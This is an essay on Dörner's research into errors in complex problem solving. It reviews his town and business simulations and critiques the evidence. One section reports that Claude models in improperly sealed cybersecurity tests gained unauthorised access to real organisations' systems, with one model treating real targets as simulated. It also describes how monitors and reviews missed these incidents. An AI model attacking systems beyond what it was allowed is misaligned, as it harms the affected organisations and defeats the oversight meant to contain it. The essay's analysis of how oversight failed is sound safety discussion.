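According to Schaub, many people gather information to confirm what they think they know, and overlook or reinterpret whatever contradicts it. They may do this even with research they have paid for. One CHOCO FINE team decided to advertise its chocolate as modern, then commissioned market research on what customers wanted and learned that they did not much care about modernity. The team kept the advertising as it was. Dörner and Güss suspect that the members were tired of discussing advertising and wanted to keep the peace. If the team had done the research before choosing a slogan, it would have had no earlier decision to defend.

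A subtler defence is to blame special circumstances, which Schaub calls *immunisierende Marginalkonditionierung* ("immunising marginal conditioning"). The person says that the model is right and would have predicted correctly in any other situation, but that something unique happened this time. A mayor who believes that lower rents always attract new residents might explain one bad year by a strike and the next by a hard winter.

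A strike or a hard winter could each explain why the residents didn't come, but such exceptions are suspicious when the mayor raises them only after a prediction has failed. A colleague can test this by asking the mayor to list the exceptions in advance. If none of them occurs next year and the residents still don't come, the mayor has to reconsider the hypothesis.

### What the better mayors asked

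Dörner's recordings showed that the successful mayors of Lohhausen came to ask fewer but more detailed questions than the others. A mayor with a rough model of the housing market needs only the figures that would complete or contradict it, but without a model there is no reason to prefer one figure to another. Asking fewer questions may therefore be a result of understanding the town, in which case telling an unsuccessful mayor to ask fewer would achieve nothing.

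Successful participants also usually repeated the answers in their own words, which unsuccessful participants did less often. For example, a mayor who was told that 353 apprentices had no training place would say, "Aha, so 353 school leavers without a training place!" The question was about apprentices, but the mayor is now talking about school leavers. This connects the number to the schools, and the mayor could go on to ask how many pupils will leave next summer.

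The participants who performed poorly typically complained, "Mir fällt nichts ein!" ("Nothing occurs to me!"). Dörner thought they were unable to think in analogies. A person needs a rough idea of an unfamiliar field's structure to ask sensible questions about it, and he argued that this idea comes from other fields. Someone might picture money in an economy as water flowing between containers, or work out how a factory makes refrigerators by thinking about rolling a cigarette.

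Comparing factory production to rolling a cigarette can help a mayor who knows nothing about manufacturing work out what to ask. Rolling a cigarette takes tobacco, paper, practised fingers and a little time, and the tobacco is useless if the paper runs out. The mayor can then ask which materials the factory needs, which of them is running short, and how long it takes to train a worker. The analogy does not have to be accurate to help in this way, and Dörner says that such comparisons are usually at least partly wrong.

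An analogy can mislead people who don't test it. When the competitor Vienna Style was selling milk chocolate successfully, a CHOCO FINE team changed its own to match. Dörner and Güss explain that Vienna Style appealed to "yuppie" customers, with whom CHOCO FINE had no special relationship. The new chocolate did not attract them, and CHOCO FINE's existing customers disliked it. The team had treated the analogy as an answer instead of using it to form questions, such as who was buying Vienna Style's chocolate.

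Dörner's evidence for the role of analogies is also weaker than his evidence for the differences in questioning. He could count questions and repetitions on the tapes, but he had to infer that poor participants ran out of ideas because they lacked analogies, and he was comparing extreme groups.

### The flies that stayed level

One MORO team stopped spraying against tsetse flies after comparing two counts taken a year apart, about 30,000 and 30,500. Stopping did the cattle great harm.

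The conclusion to draw about the insecticide from those counts depends on how fast the flies breed. Dörner and Güss do not give the real growth rate, so the rates below are made up.

| Yearly growth without spraying | Flies after a year without spraying | Flies that spraying prevented | Flies a year after spraying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30,600 | 100 | 31,110 |
| 10% | 33,000 | 2,500 | 33,550 |
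| 20% | 36,000 | 5,500 | 36,600 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 14,500 | 45,750 |

All four rows fit the team's two counts. "The spraying is useless" is true only if something like the first row is true, so the team had adopted a hypothesis about breeding without noticing. The hypothesis was odd, because the MORO briefing includes a complaint that the number of flies has increased.

The team had no figures from earlier years, so it could not tell which row was right. To measure how the fly population grows without spraying, it would have had to leave the flies alone for a year while the cattle fell ill, so spraying first and estimating the growth was a reasonable choice.

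Stopping could also have been a reasonable experiment. The last column shows what each hypothesis predicts. If the team had written down its prediction of about 31,000 flies and then counted 36,600, it would have known within a year that it was wrong and could have started spraying again. If it did not count again and the population grew by 20 per cent a year, there would have been about 63,000 flies after four years. Dörner and Güss do not report whether the team asked for another count.

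### A safeguard with nothing to report

An operator of AI systems can make the same mistake with a safeguard. A company might run its coding agents behind a filter that blocks attempts to send customer data outside the company. The filter slows every job. After six months without a leak, the operator switches it off because there seems to be no problem for it to solve.

The absence of leaks plays the same role here as the fly count did for the MORO team. If the filter blocked 40 attempts in those months, the operator would be abandoning something that worked 40 times. A log of blocked attempts therefore supplies part of the comparison that the MORO team lacked, provided someone reads it as well as the incident report.

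A filter that blocked nothing is harder to judge, because the agents may never have tried to send any data, or the filter may have missed their attempts and nobody has discovered the leaks yet. The operator can find out by planting 20 harmless imitation leaks. If the filter catches 19, it would probably have caught real leaks too, so six months without a block suggests that there were few or none. If it catches only 3, the lack of blocks is little evidence either way, and the operator should repair the filter before deciding whether the company needs it.

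Even a good test result applies only to the agents that worked behind the filter in those months, and the company may replace them with a new model next week. The MORO team could still ask about the flies, but an operator who switches the filter off also ends the record of attempts, and so loses the evidence that would show the decision was wrong.

### Test environments that were not sealed

This operator is hypothetical, but in 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that it had relied on an untested belief for about half a year. Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. In one kind of exercise, the model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the exercise to Claude as a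 simulation with no internet access. In some environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, this was false, and Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that neither company knew of it. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the misuse safeguards in its released products, which is safe only if the environment is closed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

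"These machines cannot reach the internet" was a good hypothesis because it predicts that every attempt to connect from inside will fail, which anyone could have tested by trying. Anthropic lists the checks that would have helped: validating every path to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs during them, and reading more of the transcripts or network logs afterwards. There was plenty of time for live monitoring, since the runs in question lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic did watch some high-risk tests live, but it generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

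The belief ended because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 tests it had run in which Claude could have reached the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

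Anthropic later had to revise two more beliefs. It had thought its search found every case, but the search relied on an AI agent that missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation of the models' behavior. It published both corrections on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

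| What Anthropic believed | How long it believed this | What ended the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The test environments had no internet access | At least from January to 23 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| There had been three incidents | From late July to August | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| The models attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation | From July until the later assessment | Experiments on the recorded runs |

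In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office put the delay at roughly three months, counting from April, the earliest case known at the time. Counting from the January incident doubles the delay, so the belief had lasted half a year. Anthropic's staff did find the incidents themselves, though, and the review that refuted the belief took about a day.

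This may have been methodism. Anthropic had been running such tests since February 2025, and it now says that a network containing only fictional targets may look low-risk, but that more capable models change this. That would fit a precaution that was good enough for weaker models and that nobody re-examined. But Anthropic does not say why no one checked. The cause may instead have been a misunderstanding unrelated to past success, in which each organisation thought the other had closed the connection.

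### An instruction that contained the mistake

Anthropic had passed its untested belief on to the models as a fact. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, and when it is false, it gives the model a reason to treat a real company as simulated. Since August, Anthropic has asked its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead, which still forbids access if someone has left the connection open.

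One model, Claude Mythos 5, held on to the false claim much as Schaub's people hold on to theirs. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as simulated and even treated the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. In July Anthropic largely took these statements at face value. Its researchers later tested that reading by restarting the model from points in the recorded run and changing the evidence in front of it. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the environment was simulated, making the environment look more real should have stopped it. Anthropic found that this made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous.

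The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding story. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. It is unclear whether people would react the same way, but an auditor could try the same approach by giving a colleague the raw records before the operator's explanation.

An automatic check can also share the mistaken belief. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. An auditor who relies on the operator's description to decide whether a test environment was closed has the same problem.

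### Time, incentive or ability

Supervisors of AI systems are much better placed to test their beliefs than Dörner's participants were. They have logs of nearly everything, and they can rerun an agent from the same starting point with one thing changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The MORO team could not replay a year. If supervisors still fail to test a hypothesis, they may lack the time or a reason to do so rather than the ability.

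There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of time in spring 2026. It was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge every environment that the software flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Yet Anthropic says that its wider effort to improve security that spring missed evaluations, especially outside ones. Staff seem to have spent the extra time where they already suspected trouble. Human reviewers had also dismissed some of the software's warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

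Incentives may have mattered too. A company tests its models before releasing them, so anyone who finds an open connection also delays the release. This is an inference, and Anthropic does not say that incentives influenced anyone.

Dörner and Güss would accept part of the objection. They also don't think their participants were incapable of the task, and they look for the cause in motivation, which the next section examines. Their cases also suggest that easy checks are not enough. The team with the nut chocolate had the production table in front of it, and the team with the slogan had already done the research.

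People also find in logs only what they search for. After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found no further case of similar severity. No person could have read that many transcripts, so the result again depends on a search that somebody has to test.

Anthropic now wants its partners to verify that an environment is isolated before every evaluation. This helps whether the cause was time, incentive or misplaced confidence, because the check doesn't depend on anyone having doubts. But a routine check covers only the ways out that people have thought of, and OpenAI's agents had left their environment through a flaw nobody knew about. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to put the model in the environment before the evaluation, with no internet connection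 and people watching closely, and tell it to try to get out.

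## Why the same person shows several of these patterns

In his 1983 lecture, Dörner charted the trains of thought of two participants, the weaker of whom both jumped between problems and clung to one detail. These look like opposite faults, and Dörner wanted a single mechanism that could produce either. He had already concluded that poor participants were not less intelligent or less educated, and that scientists did no better than people from the humanities. So he tried to specify what he called a generating system, a mathematical model that would behave like a good or a poor participant depending on its settings.

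### Intentions in competition

A mayor of Lohhausen had to think about the swimming pool, apprenticeships, municipal flats and new housing, but could work on only one of them at a time. People sometimes plan the order of such tasks, but often they trust that the right one will come to mind at the right moment, as when they remember at a quarter to six to buy bread. Dörner wanted to explain why a task comes to mind at a particular moment.

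He assumes that people have a constantly changing memory of their intentions. Each entry records how far the job has got, what the person wants to achieve, how long it should take, when it has to be finished, how important it is, and how effective the person expects to be at it. He abbreviates this last estimate to ef. Every intention has a "selection pressure", and the one with the highest pressure controls what the person does:

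ad = min[ w / (1 + exp(−a(t − T))), w / (1 + exp(−b(T − t))) ]

Here ad is the selection pressure (*Auswahldruck*), w is the importance of the intention, t is the present moment and T is the deadline. The numbers a and b set how steeply the pressure rises and falls, and they depend on ef. "Min" selects the smaller of the two fractions. The first fraction rises in an S-shaped curve as the deadline approaches and passes, and the second falls in the same way. The pressure therefore rises until T, where both fractions equal half of w, and falls afterwards.

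A less important job can take priority for a while because it is due first. In an invented example, repairing the pool has an importance of 4 and is due in month 4, while housing has an importance of 10 and is due in month 10. With a and b both set to 1, the pool has a pressure of 2 in month 4 and housing only 0.02, so the mayor repairs the pool. By month 8, the pressure has dropped to 0.07 for the pool and risen to 1.19 for housing.

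Dörner calls this account incomplete and says he had space only for an outline. He does not explain how to calculate a and b from ef, so the lecture alone is not enough to calculate a real mayor's next move. He also describes the pressure as highest shortly before the last moment at which the person can still finish the job, but the printed formula puts the peak exactly at T.

When work goes as expected, the pressure stays at its maximum until the job is done, then drops to zero. When it goes badly, the pressure falls and the person may switch to another intention. According to Dörner, changing ef alone can turn calm, appropriate work into jumping or encapsulation.

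### Seven failures and then the small jobs

An example shows how one rule can produce all three. It simplifies Dörner's function by leaving out deadlines and combining importance and confidence in a single value. A person has two large problems, A with a value of 10 and B with a value of 8, and a supply of small jobs, each with a value of 3. They always work on whatever has the highest value. The small jobs always succeed, so their value stays the same. Each failed attempt at a large problem multiplies its value by 0.7.

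| Attempt | Value of A | Value of B | Value of small jobs | The person works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | B |
| 3 | 7 | 5.6 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3 | B |
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3 | A |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3 | B |
| 7 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3 | A |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3 | Small jobs |

An observer would see thematic vagabonding for the first seven attempts and encapsulation from the eighth on. The encapsulation would last, because the small jobs keep succeeding and nothing makes A or B look more promising.

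Now suppose each failure multiplies the value by only 0.95. The person stays with A for five attempts, until its value drops to 7.7, and then tries B. If everything continued to fail, this person would also start to alternate, but would reach the small jobs only after 44 failures.

The difference matters because some problems can be solved only by persisting. If A can be solved on the fifth attempt, the second person solves it straight away, while the first stops after four attempts and never comes back to it.

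This could be how one mayor came to measure walking distances to telephone boxes. In the earlier example with three problems, the telephone boxes become the best choice once the chances of success for unemployment and housing have each halved twice.

The pattern also depends on whether failing at one problem lowers a person's confidence about others. Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* distinguishes a person's estimate of coping with a specific task from a general estimate of coping with the environment. In the table, a failure at A affects only A. If each failure lowered the values of both large problems by the same factor of 0.7, the person would make four attempts at A and then turn to the small jobs without trying B. On this reasoning, people jump between problems when failure lowers their confidence only about the problem they failed at,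 and retreat without jumping when it lowers their confidence in themselves generally. This follows from the simplified example, and nobody has checked it against Dörner's recordings.

Dörner thinks some people's estimates hold up because they can think in analogies, and so rarely feel helpless. He thinks analogies require a memory full of concrete examples, connected by abstract ideas that lead from one example to another.

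Dörner reports that his participants differed in self-confidence, as the theory requires. However, Buchner (1995) explains in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* that the researchers measured self-confidence in the Lohhausen study only after the participants had governed, so a mayor may have been confident because the town had prospered. Confidence may also have helped simply because the mayors had to ask an experimenter for every piece of information.

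### The emergency reaction

When people think they are unlikely to succeed, they also start to think differently about the problem, which Dörner calls an emergency reaction. They plan only as much as they think is necessary and take the first option that looks usable. They stop coordinating their measures and fall back on familiar ones. Because revising a belief takes effort, they may also keep beliefs that events have contradicted.

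At the same time, they become more inclined to attack, flee or give up, reactions that require little knowledge of the situation. Attack means trying to destroy whatever is in the way, as when participants threatened to execute factory workers. Flight includes switching to another problem. Some participants developed headaches, overslept or forgot appointments. Others suddenly became interested in discussing the purpose of the experiment, or "delegated" their insoluble problems to someone else.

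Other errors can be connected in the same way, though Dörner does not go through them all. A person who plans less will overlook more side effects. Falling back on familiar measures is methodism, and an attack on the workforce is an overcorrection. A person who no longer revises beliefs can keep a reductive hypothesis however many bad years follow.

He assumes that the relative frequency of emergency reactions depends on the estimated effectiveness:

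p = 1 − ef

Someone who rates their own effectiveness at 0.8 would react in this way with a probability of 0.2. If failures lowered that rating to 0.3, the probability would rise to 0.7. Dörner expects aggression while this probability is fairly low and the person still thinks they can win, as with the mayor who threatens the workers. As it rises and the person begins to doubt they can win, he expects more flight and resignation, as with the mayor who oversleeps.

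The formula is hard to test because Dörner does not say how to measure ef on a scale from 0 to 1. But the direction of the effect it predicts is clear enough, and it implies a vicious circle. Failure lowers the estimate, the person then plans less, and the next intervention is more likely to fail. This would explain why the good and poor mayors diverged only as the game went on.

Dörner suspects that the emergency reaction is left over from a time when people had to deal with sabre-toothed tigers. Reacting fast and in a familiar way makes more sense when facing a tiger than when responding to bad news sent by telex.

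Dörner's group programmed the theory, and he thought the computer behaved like a person. He left open whether the program could predict what any actual person would do.

### Errors that make people feel better

Helplessness cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the teams that went wrong were doing well. One CHOCO FINE team noted that its bitter chocolate was selling well and said it already knew this. It did not ask why, though the answer might have helped it sell the other kinds. Dörner and Güss see this as a way to display competence, since asking would have meant admitting that the team did not understand something.

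Their 2022 explanation uses PSI theory, which Dörner had developed in the meantime. *PSI (2013)* describes it as a computer model of how thinking, motives and emotions interact. It is based on the idea that psychologists cannot study thinking by itself. Dörner, Schaub and Detje write in *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi") that nobody thinks about anything for long without getting annoyed at not finding the answer or feeling proud of an idea.

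Dörner and Güss trace the errors mainly to three needs, which they picture as tanks that fill and empty. Approval or a smile fills the tank for affiliation, the need to belong. A prediction that comes true fills the tank for certainty. Success of any kind, even if unrelated to the task, fills the tank for competence. For instance, someone who shouts at a colleague until the colleague goes quiet may feel more competent. Disapproval and surprises count as failures, so they also drain the competence tank.

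As the feeling of competence falls, arousal rises. People decide faster and think more coarsely, so they lose sight of side effects and long-range effects. They also look for ways to refill the tank. Dörner and Güss list seven, and most of them fit cases from their simulations:

| Tendency | What the person does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding | Keeps checking or collecting information | The MORO groups that prepared for 90 minutes |
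| Flight | Moves to an area they can control | The commander who fought one fire out of three |
| Affirmative thinking | Takes in only what fits their view | The calculation that 1,000 cattle would be enough |
| Cognitive defence | Blocks or denies what contradicts their view | The team that ignored its own market research |
| Actionism | Acts in order to show that they can | The proposal to stop making milk chocolate |
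| Affiliative action | Seeks acceptance or help from the group | The dropped advertising proposal, described below |

The advertising proposal came from a member of a three-person chocolate team that had just ended a long quarrel by agreeing to decide by majority. Dörner and Güss consider the proposal very good, but the other two members rejected it. When he insisted, one of them reproached him for starting again. He gave way, and the team made a bad decision without further argument.

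The seventh tendency, exploration, differs from the others because someone who admits ignorance and looks for information may solve the problem. Dörner and Güss think that people who feel incompetent are unlikely to explore in this way.

On this view, the errors serve to relieve the person in the moment, though they make the situation worse later. Ballistic action is the clearest example, since someone who never looks at the result cannot discover a failure. Encapsulation also brings relief, because a mayor who has correctly measured a walking distance has succeeded at something.

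Dörner and Güss say that all 24 errors in their catalogue came from the wish to preserve a feeling of competence, but their table lists competence as a motive for only 16. It lists certainty or affiliation for another six and time pressure for the remaining two, one of which was the team drilling wells without planning.

The larger problem is that this theory can explain opposite errors. In its terms, a team that collects information for 90 minutes is protecting its competence, and so is a team that acts without collecting any. Dörner and Güss expect low competence to make people hesitate, but also to cause arousal that makes them decide quickly. Without a way to tell which effect will be stronger, an observer can explain either behavior only afterwards. The 1983 version at least specified an order, with attack before flight and resignation.

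One explanation is that people have habitual ways of protecting their feeling of competence. Meck (2013), in *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement* ("Managing Complexity as Managing Competence"), a dissertation that Dörner examined, distinguishes seven types of people by how they do this, including "the driven" and "the drawing-board acrobat". If a person's type stayed the same from one simulation to another, researchers could use it to predict that person's errors. But Meck charted the behaviour of only ten participants, which is a small sample for identifying seven types.

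Dörner and Güss say the theory still needs testing, and the evidence for the motives is largely their own interpretation of what people did.

### The case for limited memory and attention

There is a less psychological explanation. People can keep only a few things in mind, and a town has more than a few.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of performance. Riding a bicycle is skill-based, applying a familiar procedure is rule-based, and dealing with a new situation that no procedure covers is knowledge-based. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, James Reason built his classification of errors on these levels. Governing Lohhausen is knowledge-based. Dörner and Güss write that Reason and Rasmussen attributed errors at this level mainly to a lack of knowledge or mental resources.

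Reason included Dörner's patterns in his own list. *Human Error* (alephnaught, 2005), a blog post that reproduces Reason's headings, groups thematic vagabonding and "encysting" with "workspace limitations" and "out of sight out of mind". A mayor whose working memory is full of unemployment figures forgets about housing until a complaint comes in, and then loses track of unemployment. That looks like vagabonding, although the mayor is confident. A mayor who settles on telephone boxes may have chosen them because they are the only problem small enough to think through.

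This view is more charitable to the participants. Psych Safety's *Behind Human Error* summarises the principle of "local rationality" as the idea that people's decisions are sensible given what they know, what they can attend to and what resources they have at the time. We would then not need to suspect the fire commander of protecting his self-esteem.

The two explanations overlap more than the 2022 paper suggests. Johnson's lecture slides, in *GEMS*, credit Reason with saying that people who vagabond or encyst fail to recognise their failure and do not face up to its consequences, which is close to Dörner's view. In Dörner's account, intentions compete only because people can process so little in parallel. His 1983 version says that limited capacity makes intentions queue, and confidence determines how a person works through them. By 2022, however, he and Güss argued that cognitive limits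 were not the main cause.

Buchner reviews experiments showing that capacity does matter. In one by Hussy (1989), participants had to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. Of the mental abilities he tested, the capacity to process information predicted performance best, whether or not participants could see how the system responded. The lander is much simpler than Lohhausen, so the result doesn't establish how much capacity matters there, but it is hard to explain by motives alone.

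A single case can rarely decide between the explanations. In *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) quote a participant playing the forest-fire simulation. He could not work out how his helicopters picked up water, new fires kept starting, and he said the "water thing is making me mad". Güss and colleagues infer that an unmet need for competence raised his arousal and made his thinking coarser. But because he did not know how to work the helicopters, his forest might have burned down just as fast if he had stayed calm.

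### One supervisor with twelve agents, another with two

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare people who are overloaded but don't feel threatened with people who feel threatened but have a manageable workload. Supervisors of AI agents could include both groups. One supervisor might have twelve coding agents to watch but trust her manager's assurance that nobody will blame her for what she misses. Another might have only two agents and plenty of time, but have chosen the agents himself and soon have to defend that choice.

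| | If limited capacity causes the errors | If protecting competence causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve agents, no threat | She forgets agents that are waiting and overlooks side effects as soon as the load rises | She cannot get to everything, but keeps her priorities, asks for help and accepts corrections |
| Two agents, threatened | He makes few errors, because he has time to look | He avoids checks that might show he was wrong, takes on easy jobs or makes a show of firmness |

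These predictions are inferences from the two explanations, and no study of supervisors has tested them. In real work, the two causes would also be harder to separate. A supervisor with twelve agents will miss things, and a series of misses may convince her that she is not up to the job, which would leave her threatened as well as overloaded. The timing of her errors could still help identify the cause. Errors caused by limited capacity should rise with the number of agents, before anything has gone wrong, while errors caused by a threatened sense of competence should rise after failures, even when the number of agents stays the same.

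What people overlook is another clue to whether they are short of time or protecting a feeling of competence. Suppose a supervisor has 40 results waiting and time to open 24, and the titles show that 20 suggest the supervisor's last decision was right and 20 suggest it was wrong. A supervisor who is merely short of time might open about 12 of each, while one who is protecting a feeling of competence might open 18 of the welcome results and 6 of the others. A conscientious supervisor would probably look at the unwelcome results first.

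A threat to someone's competence is different from high stakes. In another experiment that Buchner describes, Hesse, Spies and Lüer (1983) had participants fight an epidemic in a small town. One group believed the disease was influenza and the other believed it was smallpox, but the simulated system was identical. The smallpox group was more involved, took more time and controlled the disease better. In Dörner's formula, believing the disease was smallpox raised the importance w but gave participants no reason to lower ef. Telling a supervisor that her work is important may therefore make her more careful, but telling her that she is bad at it may trigger the emergency reaction.

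The experimenters had also used a questionnaire to find out whether participants were oriented more towards success or failure. Those oriented towards success kept reflecting on their own thinking throughout the task, while the others did not keep it up, roughly as Dörner would have expected of people who doubt that they can succeed.

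## How far the evidence for the catalogue can be trusted

Both explanations of the errors assume that the errors were common and did damage. Psychologists have argued about this since newspapers reported the first results. In *Komplexes Problemlösen* ("Complex Problem Solving"), Funke (1986) reviewed the first ten years of German studies. He welcomed the new field but objected to much in the studies.

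### Whether anyone could have succeeded

Dörner and Reither answered some objections in advance when they published the Tanaland study. One was that it is trivial to show that people can't cope with an invented system they have been told little about. Dörner and Reither replied that politicians and managers are in the same position. Another was that real decision-makers know their field, to which they replied that many learn it only on the job. They accepted that groups make most real decisions, but wanted to know what each member brings to the group.

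Funke objects that the first two replies work only if the simulation resembles real situations, which he doubts the researchers had shown.

He also points out that some systems offer too little control. In one of his abstract examples, any of three disturbances can hit a system, and the person in charge has three possible responses. In one version, the right response can always produce the desired state. In another, the choice of response makes no difference under two of the three disturbances. Someone who gets bad results in the second version may have made no mistake.

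The evidence from Tanaland holds up fairly well against this objection. The region was stable at the start, and nearly all of the twelve participants, students with an average IQ of 122, destroyed that stability. An adviser who did nothing would presumably have avoided the famine. In Lohhausen, experimenters who knew the program did better than the good mayors on some variables, so better government was possible there too. But this doesn't show that a newcomer could have worked out how in time.

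Thinking aloud may also have made people perform worse. Dörner's team encouraged the mayors to do it, and Dörner and Güss encouraged the players of their forest-fire simulation to do the same. Kluwe and Reimann (1983) tested its effect in a system of ten variables and found that it clearly changed how well participants did. They suspected that it had disturbed people considerably and decided to avoid it where possible. Lohhausen's mayors had to talk to an experimenter anyway, and good and poor mayors alike thought aloud, so this can't easily explain the contrast between them, though it could explain some of the general difficulty.

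### Twelve good mayors and twelve bad ones

Dörner's group compared the best twelve of the 48 mayors with the worst twelve and left out the 24 in between. This makes any connection between behaviour and success look stronger than it is. If steadiness, meaning how little a mayor jumps between problems, correlated with success at 0.30 across all participants, and both were normally distributed, the correlation among the top and bottom quarters by success would be about 0.39. The selection alone would raise the share of the differences in success that goes along with steadiness from 9 to about 15 per cent.

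Some of the contrast may also come from how the researchers formed the groups, which was by a score that combined objective and subjective measures of success. If that score included the town's funds or employment, the poor performers were bound to do worse on them. The differences in how mayors asked questions and made decisions are more informative.

Chance is a further problem when researchers compare small groups on many characteristics. Dörner and his colleagues described their collection of personality measures as a "shotgun" approach. If they had compared two groups on 200 characteristics that had nothing to do with success, the groups would still have differed significantly on about ten of them at the 5 per cent level.

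As a safeguard, the Lohhausen researchers built a theory from part of the data, used it to predict results in another part, revised it where it failed, and tested it on a further part. Funke replied that this is a fair test only if the new data are logically independent of the old. If a theory defines "good model-building" partly by asking precise questions, for instance, then finding that good model-builders ask precise questions confirms nothing. He thought the Lohhausen theory lacked the exact definitions needed to rule this out. The researchers acknowledged the problem, writing that the close fit between theory and data was no great surprise because "the theory followed the data".

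Comparing extremes is still a sensible way to look for differences that nobody has described before. The direction of a large difference is probably right, even if its size is not. Lohhausen needed a second group of 48 mayors and predictions written beforehand, but a study that took five years is hard to repeat.

### What counts as governing well

Judging how well a mayor did in Lohhausen requires somebody to decide how much each outcome is worth, whereas everyone agrees who has won a game of chess. A mayor who builds houses, for example, has less money in the bank but fewer people looking for housing.

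Even a simulated business has this problem. Wiebke Putz-Osterloh used a small simulation called Tailorshop, in which the participant buys cloth, hires workers, installs machines and sells shirts. Consider two invented managers who each start with 100,000 in cash:

| | Cash at the end | Value of new machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who invests | 60,000 | 55,000 | 115,000 |
| Manager who doesn't | 105,000 | 0 | 105,000 |

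The manager who doesn't invest is better if the researcher counts cash, and worse if the researcher counts everything the firm owns.

Funke tested Tailorshop's scoring by using fixed rules instead of people to run the simulated firm. One measure from the earlier studies, the number of months with an upward trend, depended heavily on how much the firm invested and hardly distinguished random decisions from one of his planned strategies. His own alternative measure was less affected by investment.

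His trials also showed that a single choice of machine could make a participant look incompetent. With machines that each made 100 shirts a month and a total capacity of 600, the firm averaged just over eight months of upward trend. It averaged less than one month with the same total capacity from machines that each made 50 shirts, which needed twice as many workers.

Scoring is easier when researchers know the best solution. Thalmaier (1979) showed mathematically that the best way to land a craft in a moon-landing simulation was to let it fall freely to a certain point and then brake at full power. He could then measure how far each attempt was from that solution. Nobody had such a solution for Lohhausen. Thalmaier argued that without one, researchers can hardly say what a participant did wrong, or whether an earlier decision had already made success impossible.

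The scores may not be stable either. Strohschneider (1985) had people govern MORO more than once. The state they left the tribe in was not very consistent from one run to the next, but measures of their behaviour were more consistent. This supports cataloguing behaviours, though it also makes it harder to justify classing people as good or poor from a single run.

### Whether the errors come before the failure

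The mayors who jumped between problems may have done so because their towns were already in trouble. Anders Jansson examined this question in the MORO simulation in *Pathologies in dynamic decision making* (1994), and concluded that a set of maladaptive behaviours came before poor performance and did not result from losing control. Funke objected in *Some Pathologies in the Study of Pathologies* (1995) that Jansson had not clearly defined the pathologies.

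A participant who leaves the cattle to deal with the millet might be vagabonding or sensibly changing priorities. Without a strict definition, an observer who knows that the herd later died may be more inclined to call it vagabonding. The supposed cause of the failure would then depend partly on the observer's knowledge of the outcome.

A Swedish thesis, *Strategies and maladaptive behaviours in complex dynamic decision making*, reports that participants who ended up performing badly had received the same kind and amount of information as those who did better. A lack of information therefore probably didn't cause both the errors and the failure. The thesis also reports that people improved their mental model of the task more readily when the instructions made the task seem less opaque and complex. The experimenter chose the instructions, so this result does not depend on how the simulated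 region was faring.

Strohschneider's result also favours Jansson's view. Behaviour appeared steadier than the tribe's fortunes, which we would not expect if people were only reacting to how the tribe was doing. They seem to bring some habits with them. This is an inference, though, and behaviour may have looked steadier simply because each run contains many decisions and only one final state.

Dörner and Güss cite a more recent study by Güss, Tuason and Orduña (2015) that used WINFIRE, the forest-fire simulation. Errors predicted performance and became less frequent over time. But both errors and performance were measured within a single game, so it is unclear which came first, because a commander whose forest is burning has more opportunities to make mistakes.

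Experiments could test whether failure makes people jump between problems, and whether jumping makes them fail. Researchers could let 100 people govern MORO for five years, then send a drought to a randomly chosen 50 of them. If those 50 started jumping between problems more than the others did, failure would be causing the jumping. With another group, the researchers could randomly assign half to finish or formally suspend each problem before taking up the next. If their tribes did better than the other half's, jumping would be doing harm. Dörner's theory predicts both results, because it describes a vicious circle in which failure and jumping make each other worse.

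### Whether intelligence helps

Intelligence tests did not predict who would govern Lohhausen well. Dörner and his colleagues had expected a high correlation, but neither of the tests they used, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices and Cattell's Culture Fair Test, correlated substantially with success. The experimenters' spontaneous impressions of participants' intelligence did correlate with success, perhaps because they formed those impressions while watching the participants succeed or fail.

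The researchers looked for the fault in the intelligence tests, which, for instance, do not require people to search for information. Funke replies that the fault could lie in the measure of success, whose measurement error the researchers had not discussed. The participants were also students with above-average IQs, and when people differ little in intelligence, it can't explain much of the difference in their results.

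An invented example shows how much a poor measure can hide. Suppose that intelligence and skill at governing really correlate at 0.5. The reliability of a score is the share of the differences between people that is not due to measurement error. If it is 0.9 for the intelligence test and only 0.3 for a single run of the simulation, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of

0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26

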